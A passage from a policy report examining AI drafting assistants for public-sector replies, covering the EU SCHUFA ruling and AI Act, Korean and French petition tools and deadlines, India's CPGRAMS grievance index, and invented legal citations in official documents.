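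The EU Court of Justice interpreted these conditions in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)*, 2023). The case concerned a woman who did not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA refused to reveal how it weighted the factors in her credit score. It argued that it only provided information and that its clients made the decisions.

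The Court held that the score was a decision if it played a "determining role" in granting credit. According to the German court, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. Treating the score as only a preparatory step would have left a gap in protection, because the agency would have had no duty to explain it and the bank would not have known how to explain it.

An office that routinely signs its model's drafts could face the same argument. If the model drafts a refusal of Ms Hale's benefit and officials almost always accept its drafts, the draft may be the real decision. If so, she would have a right to meaningful information about the logic involved, and the law that authorised the system would have to let her obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

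The comparison has limits. A council controls both the draft and the final letter, so it can explain both, and the gap that worried the Court is smaller. Also, as a commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out, the ruling depends on the factual finding that banks nearly always followed a low score. A high acceptance rate doesn't prove the same thing about officials, because if 98% of drafts are correct, a careful official will sign about 98% of them. Better evidence is whether officials open the file, have time to read it and reject the drafts that are wrong. Officials who do this are deciding, even if they rarely reject a draft, but if they sign without looking, the council will struggle to show that a person decided.

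### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classifies systems as high-risk if they evaluate whether people are eligible for essential public benefits. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main requirements for these systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then must comply only if their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The duty to mark AI-generated text as artificial applies sooner, and providers whose systems were on the market before August 2026 had until 2 December 2026 to comply.

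Draft examples from the European Commission help show whether a drafting assistant might count as high-risk. The Commission published them for consultation on 19 May 2026, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission consults on draft guidelines clarifying classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, a chatbot is high-risk if it answers a case handler's legal questions about a particular person's benefit application, even if the handler remains responsible for the decision. A chatbot that only looks up facts, such as the applicant's age, is exempt if the handler reviews the information. Tools that translate applications or summarise medical reports are also exempt under similar conditions. Software that only suggests who should assess an application falls outside the benefits category, but software that ranks applicants by eligibility and urgency is high-risk.

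By analogy, an assistant that proposes whether to restart Ms Hale's payments is probably high-risk, because its draft contains a legal answer about her case. It would have a better claim to exemption if it only put into words a decision that an official had already recorded. Colombia's Constitutional Court made a similar distinction when it upheld a judgment because the judge had decided before consulting ChatGPT. An office shouldn't count on the exemption, though, because the draft guidelines require a narrow reading of it, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Exempt systems must still go into an EU database, with less information than before, according to another firm, Steptoe.

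## South Korea and France: government tools that draft replies

South Korea has put a drafting assistant on e-People, the national website where people petition public bodies. France has tried one on Services Publics+, a government site where people comment on their dealings with public services. The Korean tool is more relevant to this report because it drafts replies to petitions that have legal deadlines.

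### Korean time limits

The Ministry of the Interior and Safety's *Civil Petitions Treatment Act* (2017) gives petitioners a right to an "expeditious, fair, kind, and lawful response". For applications such as permits and licences, each agency must set and publish its own time limits. For everything else, the Act leaves the limits to a presidential decree. The Ministry of the Interior and Safety (2024) lists a separate article of that decree for each type of petition. The long-standing limits are:

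| Type of petition | Limit |
|---|---|
| Application for a permit, licence or official confirmation | Set by each agency |
| Question about what a law means | 14 days |
| Question about a procedure or system | 7 days |
| Suggestion for improving administration | 14 days |
| Grievance | 7 days |
| Simple request or report of an everyday nuisance | At once |

Saturdays and holidays don't count. For periods of six days or more, the day of receipt is day one, whereas the EU institutions start counting on the following day. A petition with a 14-day limit that arrives on Monday 2 November 2026 is therefore due on Thursday 19 November, which is W(s, 13) in the notation used earlier. Software built on the EU rule would use W(s, 14) and show 20 November, so any reply sent that day would be late.

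Agencies count periods of five days or less in hours, with eight working hours to a day. Suppose an agency allows three days for a certificate and an application arrives at 3 p.m. on a Monday. If the office works from nine to six with an hour for lunch, the 24 working hours end at 3 p.m. on Thursday. A database that stores only the date can't show whether a reply sent that Thursday was on time.

As in Colombia, a misclassified petition can get the wrong deadline. If Ms Hale sent her email about her housing benefit to a Korean office on 2 November, it would probably count as a grievance, due on 10 November. A model that classified it as a question about what the benefit rules mean would set the deadline at 19 November instead.

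The Act also forbids an agency to delay a petition just because there is still time before the deadline. So an office can't hold finished replies until the last day, or have its software push easy cases to the back of the queue because they aren't due yet. Time spent checking a draft isn't this kind of delay, since the official is still working on the petition.

The Act lists nine groups of petitions that need no answer on the merits, including matters before a court, disputes between private individuals and personnel decisions about an agency's own staff. The agency must still tell the petitioner why it won't act. A model could easily misapply the exception for private disputes. If someone reports a neighbour's illegal building work and describes the quarrel that followed, the council is still responsible for the building work, even though the quarrel is private.

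When an agency rejects a petition, it must give its reasons and explain how to challenge the result. An official can quickly check that a draft contains both.

### Extensions after May 2026

An office can normally extend a deadline once, by up to the length of the original period, and a second time only if the petitioner agrees. According to Asia Business Daily's *Preventing Unnecessary Extensions in Petition Processing* (2026), e-People handles about 12 million petitions a year, and officials extend the deadline for about 1.6 million of them. In roughly 390,000 of those cases, officials recorded the reason as "other".

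An amendment to the decree, in force since 6 May 2026, limits extensions to unavoidable circumstances such as coordination with other agencies, checks of the facts, site visits and natural disasters. A heavy workload or a delay in assigning the case no longer justifies an extension.

Under this change, an office can't extend a deadline because of its workload, so a busy office has more reason to use a drafting assistant and more temptation to send the drafts with little checking. But the law does allow an extension when an official doubts a draft and needs to look into the facts. An official who can't confirm why Ms Hale's payments stopped could extend the deadline to find out, provided that someone then does the checking. Leaving her case in a queue for another week would be a workload delay, which isn't a valid reason to extend.

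The extension notice also needs checking. A model asked to write one will probably give an acceptable reason, such as coordination with another agency, even if nobody has contacted that agency. The software could withhold the notice until the case record contains the request to the other agency or the date of the site visit.

The amendment, which followed a government computer outage in September 2025, also excludes from the period any time when a system failure made processing impossible. This probably wouldn't apply if only an office's drafting assistant failed, because officials could still write letters themselves.

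### The drafting service on e-People

The Anti-Corruption and Civil Rights Commission, which runs the e-People petition portal, launched its drafting service as a pilot on 30 June 2025. The portal receives more than 10 million petitions a year, according to *ACRC Introduces Generative AI to the e-People System*, an announcement republished by the International Ombudsman Institute. The model extracts the key points of a petition and drafts a reply for the official handling it. The draft includes that official's name, department and telephone number. The Commission developed the service in-house and adapted the model's output to the style of Korean official letters.

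Extracting the key points first is a sensible design, but any point the model misses at this stage will also be missing from the draft. If the model lists only two of Ms Hale's three questions, the draft will answer only those two. An official who compares the draft with the list won't notice the omission, so they have to compare it with her original email.

The contact details let a petitioner who spots a mistake phone someone with access to the file. But the official style might make errors harder to see, because a model trained to write like the ministry produces fewer of the clumsy sentences that can prompt a busy official to look again.

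A second service, launched the same day, translates petitions from foreign residents. It detects which of 16 languages the petitioner used and gives the official a Korean version. The Commission expects this to reduce translation costs and prevent leaks of personal information, since officials no longer have to send petitions to outside translators.

Translation can introduce errors that checking the draft won't catch. Suppose a tenant writes in Vietnamese that he did not receive a notice, and the Korean translation leaves out the "not". The draft may be a correct reply to the Korean text but not to his complaint, and an official who can't read Vietnamese couldn't notice. The announcement describes translation into Korean only, so the tenant may also get an answer he can't read. As a simple protection, the office could send him a short summary of his petition in Vietnamese, based on the Korean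 text, and ask whether it is right. For a petition with a seven-day limit, that message would have to go out on the first day.

Other parts of the government have since added their own tools. The agriculture ministry's tool reads petitions as they arrive, finds the responsible department and drafts a reply (Kim, 2026, *연 1만7000건 농식품 민원, AI가 읽고 답변 초안까지 만든다*). The ministry receives about 17,000 petitions a year, or roughly 70 each working day, few enough for officials to read every one. e-People receives about 48,000 each working day. If a model drafted all of those replies and one in a thousand were sent with a material error, about 48 people each working day would get a seriously wrong letter.

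The Commission appears not to have published the drafting service's accuracy, the share of drafts that officials edit, or any measurement of the time saved. In its announcement, it says only that it expects faster and more faithful answers.

The nearest Korean figures come from a university prototype unconnected to the Commission's tool. *Minwon 99*, by Choi, Song and colleagues, describes a system that finds similar past petitions and softens abusive language before the official reads it. The researchers showed a demonstration video to 22 officials who had answered petitions on e-People. On a seven-point scale, the officials rated the search for similar cases 6.27 and the softening of abuse 5.23. They rated their agreement that the system would greatly reduce handling time at 5.14.

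That last number measures what people expected after watching a video, so it isn't evidence of time saved. The officials' worries may be more useful. They doubted that the model's summaries would be accurate or that it could handle complex petitions, and they asked who would be liable for a summary error.

The softening feature shows why they had reason to worry. When Choi and colleagues ran it on 15,000 comments from a Korean hate-speech dataset, the average "clean" score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.41. The researchers note that this score doesn't measure how much of the original content survives, and that cleaner text tends to preserve less of it. An angry petitioner often puts the important fact and the insult in the same sentence. Officials can open the original text in the prototype, and would need to read it before answering.

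### Petitions that only look like duplicates

The Commission planned a larger analysis system for the second half of 2025, and a pilot has been running since 5 February 2026. Guava News' *Siheung City Pilot Tests Generative AI for Frequent, Duplicate Civil Complaints* (2026) describes one part of the system, which groups similar or identical petitions so that officials can manage them as a single unit. Siheung is testing this part along with the land ministry and the city of Incheon.

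A group reply makes sense for campaigns. If 300 people object to a new bus route in the same words, writing 300 separate replies would waste time, and the replies might contradict one another. But a group reply can miss a detail that only one petition contains. Suppose one of the 300 adds that she uses a wheelchair and the new stop has no ramp. A reply explaining the route change would not address the ramp, yet the system would record all 300 petitions as answered.

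Minwon 99 illustrates how software can miss her point. It turns each petition into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text, and compares two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. One extra sentence about a ramp may barely change the direction of a long petition's vector. The Commission may use a different method, but any method that measures overall resemblance has this problem.

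The Act has a better test for repeated petitions. To decide whether two petitions have the same content, the agency must consider their nature, their similarity and relationship, and whether it would have to give the same reply to both. For a group of petitions, the last factor is the one that matters. An office could have the model list the points in each petition and mark any that the group reply doesn't answer. The woman's petition would then go to an official because the group reply doesn't address the ramp, even if the rest of her petition was similar to the others.

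Grouping also complicates deadlines. If the 300 petitions arrive over two weeks, each has its own due date, and the office can't hold the early ones until the group is complete. It has to answer the whole group by the earliest due date and reply separately to any petition that arrives after the group reply has gone out.

### Closing a repeated petition

A mistaken match can do more harm when the same person writes again. If someone submits the same petition three or more times without a justifiable reason, the Act lets the agency close later ones once it has replied twice. The rule also covers a person who sends one petition to several agencies, but not applications for permits and the like.

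An October 2024 amendment to the decree widened this power. Officials may now close a petition submitted more than three times even if its content differs slightly, after considering its purpose and whether it obstructs their work. They may also close abusive petitions without a reply.

The police have used the new rules mainly against repetition. Asia Business Daily's *Police Immediately Close Up to 20 Civil Petitions With Abusive Language* reports 1,464 closures between December 2024 and September 2025, including 584 in August 2025. Of the total, 1,115 were for repeated petitions and 148 for abusive language. Petitioners can object and ask for a review, but without the number of successful objections, we can't tell how often the police closed a petition that deserved an answer.

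There are good reasons for the power. A traffic officer told the newspaper that drivers unhappy about a fine used to file the same information requests repeatedly, and that closing them leaves more time for road safety. Academics who study policing supported the rule because abuse harms the officials who have to read it. But it can be hard to tell abuse from fair criticism. One investigator in Seoul closed a case after a petitioner repeatedly protested with remarks such as "Is this really the best the police can do?", which some readers would call an insult and others a fair question.

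People make these decisions, but a drafting assistant could lead them to make more wrong ones. For example, a resident might report a broken streetlight in March and get a general letter about the city's maintenance programme. In April she writes again and gets much the same letter, because the model used the first reply as its example. In May she reports that the light is now sparking beside a playground, but software marks her message as another petition about the same streetlight. After one more such exchange, an official may close her petitions unread.

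An office can close a repeated petition only if the petitioner has no justifiable reason for writing again. If the earlier replies never said when the city would repair the light, she has one. Before closing the petition, an official should check that the earlier replies addressed its substance and that the new message adds nothing new. Otherwise, the office could count two poorly drafted automatic letters as answers and use them to justify not replying.

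Lee (2026), in *South Korea to designate civil servants to handle repeat, abusive complaints*, reported in June that every agency would appoint a "conflict resolution officer" to oversee repeated and unusual petitions. If this officer sees all of an agency's closures, they might notice a bad pattern, though the government presents the job mainly as protection for staff.

### A legal assistant for every official

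On 14 July 2026, South Korea opened an AI legal-research assistant to all central and local government officials as a pilot. According to the law firm Shin & Kim's note *공무원이 직접 만든 ‘AI 법령 비서’ 시범 개시* (2026), three ministries built it in about a month on a shared government platform. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation with a database of about 60,000 Supreme Court precedents, 240,000 items on statutes and administrative rules, and 50,000 local rules.

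The local rules come from only five regions: Seoul, Incheon, Daejeon, Sejong and Gyeonggi. If an official in Busan asks a question, the assistant has no Busan ordinances to draw on. It might then rely on national law alone, or on a similar rule from another city. The official would need to see which region each cited rule came from, and the assistant should abstain when it lacks the relevant region's rules.

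The assistant's answers are material for an intermediate review, not final legal judgments. That distinction is easy to keep when an official is preparing a policy, but much harder when a petition asks what a law means, because the legal answer is then the reply itself. An official who pastes it into a letter makes it the agency's position. Invented precedents have already appeared in Korean official documents, so the official should at least open each cited source before using the answer.

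Shin & Kim expect companies and citizens to get faster and more accurate answers when they ask ministries about the law. Faster answers seem likely, but no one has published a test of their accuracy.

### Planned Korean safeguards

The South Korean government reported a wider AI strategy to the cabinet on 25 August 2026. According to Park (2026), in *복지·세금도 AI가 24시간 상담…2027년 ‘AI국민비서’ 도입*, it includes an ethics standard for public-sector AI and an impact assessment, both meant to address privacy, security and ethical problems. Kang (2026), in *내년부터 세금·돌봄도 AI 상담…‘AI 정부’ 뭐가 달라지나*, also describes them as measures to reduce side effects.

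The tools are spreading faster than the safeguards. The same strategy extends OnAI, a work platform that helps officials review laws and draft reports, to 47 central agencies by December. Seoul Shinmun's *“보고서에 회의록 정리까지”…‘AI 동료’에 공직사회 확 달라졌다* (2026) puts the number in October at 25. Herald Business reported that the Commission's new chairperson, Jeong Il-yeon, has also made an AI overhaul of the petition system a priority. If the impact assessment comes after these systems are in daily use, there will be no record of how offices performed before to compare them with, unless somebody is collecting it now.

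### The French trial on Services Publics+

In October 2023 the French government began a trial in which volunteer officials used generative AI to answer comments on Services Publics+. People use the site to describe a good or bad experience with a public service, and that service can reply. The model drafted a reply and the official decided whether to use it.

These comments have no statutory deadline, so people who get a late reply lose no legal right. The trial therefore can't show what officials do with a doubtful draft the day before a legal deadline, when they are most likely to send it anyway.

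The replies are also easier to write. Someone who complains about a long wait at a tax office mostly wants an acknowledgement, an explanation and perhaps a telephone number, and the official can often write a good reply without opening a personal file. An official can't answer Ms Hale's question without opening her file, so a high rate of accepted drafts on Services Publics+ wouldn't carry over to housing benefit.

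Reply times from a trial like this can also mislead. Suppose officials use the model for simple comments, which they would have answered in two days anyway, and write the difficult replies themselves in eight. The drafted replies will look four times as fast even if the model saved no time. Using volunteers weakens the comparison further, since they are probably keener on the tool than their colleagues. A fair test would assign comments to the model at random and measure the time from each comment's arrival to its reply.

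If officials edit few drafts, the drafts could be good, or the officials could be checking them carelessly. To find out which, the organisers could have other officials grade a sample of replies without knowing which ones the model wrote.

A trial of this kind can test whether officials find the drafts useful, whether the tone suits an unhappy member of the public, and how much rewriting routine replies need. It is reasonable to learn these things first, on a channel where mistakes do little harm. The risk comes from exceptions, such as a comment that begins with a complaint about a rude receptionist and ends with a request to restart a payment. If that counts as a formal request, failing to answer it could amount to a refusal under French rules on silence. The official should direct the person to the right service before posting a friendly reply.

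### Who sends the reply, and who knows about the model

In both countries, an official sees the drafts from these tools before the public does, but not every Korean service works this way. In December 2025, Gwangju, a city in Gyeonggi Province, began testing a chatbot and an overnight telephone bot (6 p.m. to 8.30 a.m.) that answer residents directly. Asia Business Daily's *Gwangju City Becomes First in Korea to Launch Generative AI Administrative Services* says the city would check accuracy, speed and satisfaction during the pilot, but gives no results. A wrong answer from the telephone bot reaches the caller at once, whereas an official has a chance to stop one on e-People.

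In its announcement, the Commission mentions stronger security for petition data but not whether it will keep the model's drafts. If it deletes them, as Britain's Crown Prosecution Service does, nobody can later tell a model's error from an official's. When the software groups petitions, the office also needs a record of which ones it grouped and why.

Services Publics+ publishes comments and replies, so journalists and researchers can look for replies that repeat the same phrases or miss the point, without asking the government for its logs. e-People allows some of this too, and Choi and colleagues collected 20,000 anonymised petitions from its public pages for their prototype. But many petitions concern private matters that an agency shouldn't publish, and errors in replies to those petitions often do the most harm.

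The Commission's announcement doesn't mention telling Korean petitioners that a model drafted their reply. They see an official's name and telephone number, so they will assume that this person wrote the reply. French law requires a notice on individual decisions based on algorithmic processing, but a reply to an online comment is not normally such a decision.

A notice that a model drafted the reply gives the petitioner a reason to check that the letter fits their case, though it might also lead people to distrust correct letters. One can argue that a notice is unnecessary when an official has read the reply and takes responsibility for it, just as nobody expects a letter to mention its template. But this argument holds only if the official did read the reply, and the petitioner can't know that. A more useful notice would say what the official checked, for example that they opened the petitioner's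 file, and give a number to ring if the letter doesn't match the facts.

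## India: a 21-day target and the quality of replies

India's central grievance portal, the Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS), does much the same job as South Korea's e-People, but the Indian government also ranks its ministries in public every month, largely by how quickly they close cases. The portal's monthly reports show what can happen to replies under a speed target, whether or not a language model drafts them.

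### A deadline set by memo

People can file a complaint about a public service with CPGRAMS online, through an app, by post or at any of more than 500,000 local service centres. The portal received about 300,000 grievances in 2014 and around 2.7 million in 2024, according to the Press Information Bureau's *Centralised Public Grievance Redress and Monitoring System (CPGRAMS)* (2026), a government factsheet. The Department of Administrative Reforms and Public Grievances (DARPG) runs the portal, and about 109,000 grievance officers across government handle the cases.

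DARPG's *Comprehensive guidelines for handling the Public Grievances*, an office memorandum of 23 August 2024, cut the response deadline from 30 days to 21. The memo is an administrative instruction and describes the limit only as "advised". Several Indian states have passed laws that guarantee particular services, such as certificates, within a fixed time, often with fines for officials who are late. The memo gives CPGRAMS petitioners no such right to a reply within 21 days, though a late reply will slightly lower the ministry's score.

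Officers should resolve urgent grievances within three days. If an ordinary case will take more than 21 days, they may send an interim reply. Ministries can suggest longer limits for difficult categories, and DARPG promised them an algorithm that would calculate a suitable limit from past cases. The algorithm would recommend too little time if officers had closed those cases quickly without solving them.

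The memo also has sensible rules on the quality of replies. An officer must not close a grievance by saying that it belongs to another ministry, and should try to transfer it instead. If a document is missing, the officer must make a genuine effort to get it before closing the case. The officer must also give proper reasons for a refusal. After resolving a grievance, the officer files an action taken report explaining what the office did, and uploads any order the office relied on. A dissatisfied petitioner can appeal to a more senior official, who has 30 days to examine the case independently.

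### Thirteen days and 76% satisfied

DARPG's *CPGRAMS & Digital Pension Reforms* (2026), a written answer to members of parliament, reports that CPGRAMS received 1,520,576 grievances between 1 January and 15 July 2026. This total probably includes grievances against state governments, because central ministries received only about 1.08 million by the end of June. Central ministries took an average of 13 days to dispose of their grievances, according to the written answer, or 14 days according to the factsheet published four days later.

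In 2014 the average was 157 days, so the improvement is large, and it matters most to people who are waiting for money. In its monthly report on CPGRAMS for June 2026, DARPG chose to publish the success story of a man in Jharkhand whose two provident fund claims had been pending for over 50 days. He complained through CPGRAMS and received both payments within 11 days.

An average disposal time leaves out cases that are still open. At the end of June, central ministries had 78,793 open cases, and about 32% of them (roughly 25,000) were more than 21 days old. The average also differed widely between departments. That month, the postal department took three days and the income tax board took 34.

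The government also reports a satisfaction rate of 76% for the first half of 2026, based on a call centre's phone calls to petitioners after an officer has closed their case. Under the 2024 guidelines, operators phone petitioners about every closed grievance, but the call centre recorded 266,560 responses about central ministries in those six months, about a quarter of the 1.09 million closures.

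Of those responses, 152,233 concerned grievances recorded as resolved and 114,327 concerned grievances recorded as not resolved, although an officer had closed them all. The 76% covers only the resolved group. The monthly figures add up to 116,280 satisfied petitioners, or 44% of everyone who responded.

The choice of denominator can reverse the apparent trend. In September 2024, the month after the new guidelines, around 54% of all respondents were satisfied with how central ministries had handled their grievances, according to India Education Diary's *DARPG Unveils 29th Monthly Report on CPGRAMS* (2024). If the call centre asked similar questions in both years, satisfaction among all respondents then fell to 44%, whereas the two published figures, which use different denominators, show a rise from 54% to 76%. This doesn't prove that the 21-day limit caused the fall, but satisfaction has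 not risen with faster closures.

Even 44% may be too high, because the guidelines keep some closures out of the feedback process. These include suggestions, new requests for a benefit, cases closed for lack of information, and complaints that an officer considers frivolous or says can't be resolved. Many of these petitioners are presumably unhappy. Satisfaction is also only a rough guide to the quality of a reply, since a petitioner may resent a correct refusal or be pleased with a promise that the office won't keep.

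### How India scores its ministries

DARPG has ranked ministries since May 2023 with the Grievance Redressal Assessment and Index. It publishes the results in its monthly reports, the 51st of which, for July 2026, came out in August (Odisha Diary's *Department of Administrative Reforms and Public Grievances releases 51st Monthly Report* (2026)). The index has four dimensions and 11 indicators:

| Dimension | Indicator | Share of total score |
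|---|---|---|
| Efficiency (45%) | Grievances closed with an action taken report within 21 days | 20.25% |
| | Appeals decided within 30 days | 6.75% |
| | Corruption complaints resolved | 6.75% |
| | Average resolution time | 4.5% |
| | Officers without more than 100 overdue grievances | 6.75% |
| Feedback (30%) | Few appeals compared with closures | 15% |
| | Satisfied petitioners | 15% |
| Domain (15%) | Urgent complaints resolved | 9% |
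| | Few grievances filed under "Others" | 6% |
| Organisational commitment (10%) | Number of officers compared with grievances | 3% |
| | Active officers | 7% |

The indicator with the most weight is the share of the ministry's grievances that month, including those left over from the month before, that were closed on time with a report. This and the other indicators that reward closing cases or clearing them quickly make up 54% of the score. Petitioners' reactions make up 30%, and the satisfaction indicator also counts people who said the resolution was partial or late. The indicator for active officers, defined as those who log in more than five times in the month, has nearly half as much weight as satisfaction.

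DARPG's report for January 2026 included the scores but not enough data to reproduce them. In February, DARPG stopped normalising the scores so that ministries could check the calculation more easily, and it now publishes the data behind each indicator. This is an improvement because anyone can see how a ministry earned its rank.

The telecommunications department ranked first among the larger ministries and departments in April 2026, scoring 0.801 out of 1. According to DARPG's report for that month, the department closed 87% of its caseload on time with an action taken report and took seven days on average. But it received appeals equal to 32% of its closures, and only 49% of feedback calls counted as satisfied, a figure that includes partial and late resolutions. The petroleum ministry had the best feedback score of the 40 larger bodies, with 68% satisfied, but it took 24 days on average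 and ranked 37th.

The index has one good protection against empty closures, which is that a case closed without an action taken report earns no credit on the main indicator. In June the power ministry closed 1,525 grievances on time but filed reports on only 155 of them, so it scored about 10% on that indicator. It still came tenth out of 42, helped by an average resolution time of one day and very few appeals. The call centre made only 23 feedback calls about its cases. The other 1,370 cases may have been suggestions or other messages that aren't grievances, which don't require reports, but someone should read a sample of them.

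### Raising a score with weak replies

Suppose an office has 1,000 grievances to deal with in a month. It closes 600 within 21 days, in 14 days on average, with proper replies and reports. Appeals equal 20% of its closures, and 55% of the petitioners it hears from are satisfied. The other 400 cases need real work, such as correcting an old employment record, and stay open.

The next month it has the same caseload, but a manager who wants a better rank tells staff to close 300 of the difficult cases with a report saying that the office has forwarded the matter "for necessary action". These closures take two days on average. Assume that half of the 300 petitioners appeal and that only one in ten is satisfied. The number of appeals rises from 120 to 270, and the number of satisfied petitioners from 330 to 360, out of 900 closures. If the other indicators stay the same, the change in the office's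 score out of 100 is:

ΔS = 20.25 × Δt + 4.5 × (reduction in average days / 21) − 15 × Δp + 15 × Δs

Here t is the share of the caseload closed on time, p is appeals as a share of closures and s is the share of petitioners who are satisfied.

| Indicator | Before | After | Effect on score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed on time with a report | 60% | 90% | +6.1 |
| Average resolution time | 14 days | 10 days | +0.9 |
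| Appeals as a share of closures | 20% | 30% | −1.5 |
| Satisfied petitioners | 55% | 40% | −2.3 |
| Total | | | +3.2 |

The office gains 3.2 points without solving any more problems. In June, that gain would have moved the body in 17th place up to about ninth.

Appeals and satisfaction do reflect the problem, and a reader who looked at them separately would notice that something was wrong, but they carry too little weight to change the result. Even if all 300 petitioners appealed and none was satisfied, the office would lose 6.75 points on feedback and still come out about 0.2 points ahead.

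The indicator for appeals decided within 30 days could encourage better first replies, because poor ones might lead to more appeals than senior officials can handle in time. But those officials can also meet the deadline by giving appeals weak replies, because the index counts appeals decided in time, regardless of how many succeed.

Some petitioners won't show up in the feedback indicators. A person who gives up doesn't appeal, and a person who files the grievance again instead of appealing gives the office another case it can close on time. If the officer records that a grievance can't be resolved, no feedback call follows. If all 300 closures were recorded this way and still counted as closed with a report, the satisfaction rate would stay at 55% and the office would gain 5.4 points.

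The guidelines allow interim replies, but an officer gets no credit on the main indicator for honestly telling a petitioner that a case needs more time. If she says on day 20 that she needs two more weeks and then solves the problem on day 34, the case counts as late in the index, while a colleague who sends a useless final reply on day 20 gets full credit.

A drafting assistant would make this easier, because a model can write 300 action taken reports in minutes. The best argument for having one is that it could also free officers to work on the 400 difficult cases. Under this index, though, the office would score higher by closing the cases than by solving them.

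### What DARPG found in closed cases

DARPG, the department that runs the portal, has good evidence that officers close grievances without solving them. In April 2026 it began publishing reviews of the categories with the most grievances, ten at a time. For each category, it read a random sample of about 50 action taken reports together with the petitioners' feedback.

The biggest category concerned PM-KISAN, which pays farmers income support in instalments. Between 2022 and 2025, farmers filed 152,102 grievances because their payments had stopped after a few instalments. The agriculture department sent a uniform template reply and forwarded the cases to state governments. Farmers then filed again, and DARPG concluded that "procedural disposal does not reliably restore instalment payments".

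The April review found similar problems elsewhere:

- The provident fund organisation marked corrections to members' details as resolved when the records appeared unchanged. In cases about delayed payments, some people filed three or four grievances before they got a resolution.
- Tax officials closed refund cases after passing an internal order, although the money had not reached the taxpayer.
- Replies to complaints about misconduct by bank staff used phrases such as "customer has been suitably communicated", often with little sign that anyone had investigated.
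- The telecommunications department, which came first in the same month's ranking, closed several complaints about poor coverage after generic assurances about improving the network.

In its June review, DARPG found that officials repeatedly closed complaints about dangerous roads by telling people that another agency was responsible or that the matter had been referred to it. The guidelines forbid closing a case just because it belongs to someone else. Replies about Aadhaar, the national identity number, often ended with a standard line such as "advised suitably". Some letters answering complaints about errors in military pay didn't mention the error.

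Samples of 50 are too small to give a reliable rate for a whole ministry, and DARPG doesn't say how many of the 50 were bad. It also chose categories where the same problems recur, so the average grievance probably gets a better reply. Still, the findings fit the call centre's figures, in which 43% of responses concerned cases closed without being resolved.

The reviews also suggest what a good reply contains. In PM-KISAN cases about land documents, satisfied petitioners had dealt with officials who checked the facts, explained the position clearly and helped them finish the process. Officials do most of that work before anyone writes a letter. A model with the record can explain why a payment stopped, but it can't persuade a former employer to sign a form.

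A model trained on old CPGRAMS replies might make it harder to detect the habit of forwarding a case and calling it closed. An auditor can now find many of the weakest replies in seconds by searching for "advised suitably". If a model wrote each petitioner a polite, specific letter that still solved nothing, that search would find none of them.

### AI at intake

Most of the AI that the government describes on CPGRAMS works on incoming grievances. Samadhan Didi, a voice chatbot launched on 30 May 2026, lets people register a grievance by speaking in any of India's 22 official languages. It asks follow-up questions, identifies the ministry and category, and routes the case to an officer. This should help people who find written forms difficult, and officers have less excuse to close a grievance when it is complete.

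The categories could still cause errors. DARPG's list includes "Stoppage of installments after issue of few installments" and "Non-Receipt of PM-KISAN Instalments". A farmer's complaint that his money hasn't come could fit either, and the real cause may be a land document that a state official hasn't approved, which is a third category. The chatbot should read its summary back to him before registering the case, since he may not be able to check a written version.

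AI also helps to decide which messages deserve an answer. Under the guidelines, it moves suspected spam, abuse and frivolous complaints to a separate box. If the officer agrees with the label, the system closes the complaint without further action or a feedback call. Like the British Foreign Office's triage tool, this relies heavily on one quick human check, and an officer with hundreds of overdue cases has an incentive to agree with the label.

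Neither the answer to parliament nor the factsheet mentions a tool that drafts replies. The members of parliament had asked about AI for sorting grievances, so the minister may have had no reason to bring up drafting. Individual ministries may also have their own drafting tools. The central portal does offer automatic translation, so that officers can answer in the petitioner's language.

### The hybrid model

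On 17 June 2026 Jitendra Singh, the minister responsible for public grievances, announced a hybrid model that combines AI with what he called human intelligence. "AI alone may not be giving the optimal results," he said, according to the Indian news agency ANI (*Govt Develops AI-HI Hybrid Model to Boost Citizen Grievance Redressal*, 2026). Singh said the government had first concentrated on disposing of grievances and had achieved high disposal rates, but feedback showed that people often remained dissatisfied after the formal disposal of their case.

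The diagnosis is frank, and the call centre's figures support it. The remedy is harder to judge because the minister didn't explain which cases go to a person, at what stage, or how much time that person has. "Hybrid" could mean that an official investigates every difficult grievance or that one approves the software's suggestions all day. The minister also attributed the growth in complaints to the government's responsiveness, which is plausible, but some of the growth must come from people who filed the same grievance several times.

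Senior officials already review some cases. In June they held 24 review meetings across central ministries and resolved 22 cases, in a month with 199,968 closures. The top official in the Department of Financial Services has personally reviewed 20 randomly selected closed grievances every month since January 2024, according to webindia123's *Finance Ministry strengthens pension grievance redressal through senior-level monitoring* (2026). The sample is small, but random selection is a good idea because it can turn up a bad reply even when the petitioner never appealed.

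The government plans something similar on a larger scale. According to the factsheet, the next version of CPGRAMS will use AI to assess how well officers resolved each grievance and identify cases they merely transferred or closed "without effective resolution". A checker that reads only the reply would miss the provident fund cases, where the office wrote that it had corrected a record but the record hadn't changed. To catch those, it would need access to the record, or at least an answer from the petitioner.

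This check's effect will also depend on whether DARPG uses it in the index. If closures that fail the check no longer counted as on time, the manager in the example would lose the 6.1 points that made the weak replies worthwhile.

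## Invented law in official documents: errors, model uncertainty and human checking

The worst replies on India's grievance portal were so vague that anyone could see the office had done nothing. A language model can instead invent law and cite it precisely, with a section number and the name of a court case. The petitioner has little reason to doubt such a reply, and an official in a hurry may not doubt it either.

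### False citations in official documents

In 2025 the Australian employment department published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the computer system that penalises jobseekers. The review, priced at about A$440,000, cited nonexistent academic works and a quotation that appears in no court judgment. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic in Sydney, noticed the problem when he saw that it credited a colleague with a book outside her field. The lawyer Jeong Ho-seon (2026) recounts in *AI가 지어낸 오류, 미검증 책임 따른다* that Deloitte removed 14 of the 141 references in a corrected version and repaid part of its fee.

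Deloitte should have opened the sources before delivering the report, and the department could have opened a few before publishing it. The department maintained that the recommendations still stood. That may well be true, but people whose payments depend on that system had to take its word for it.

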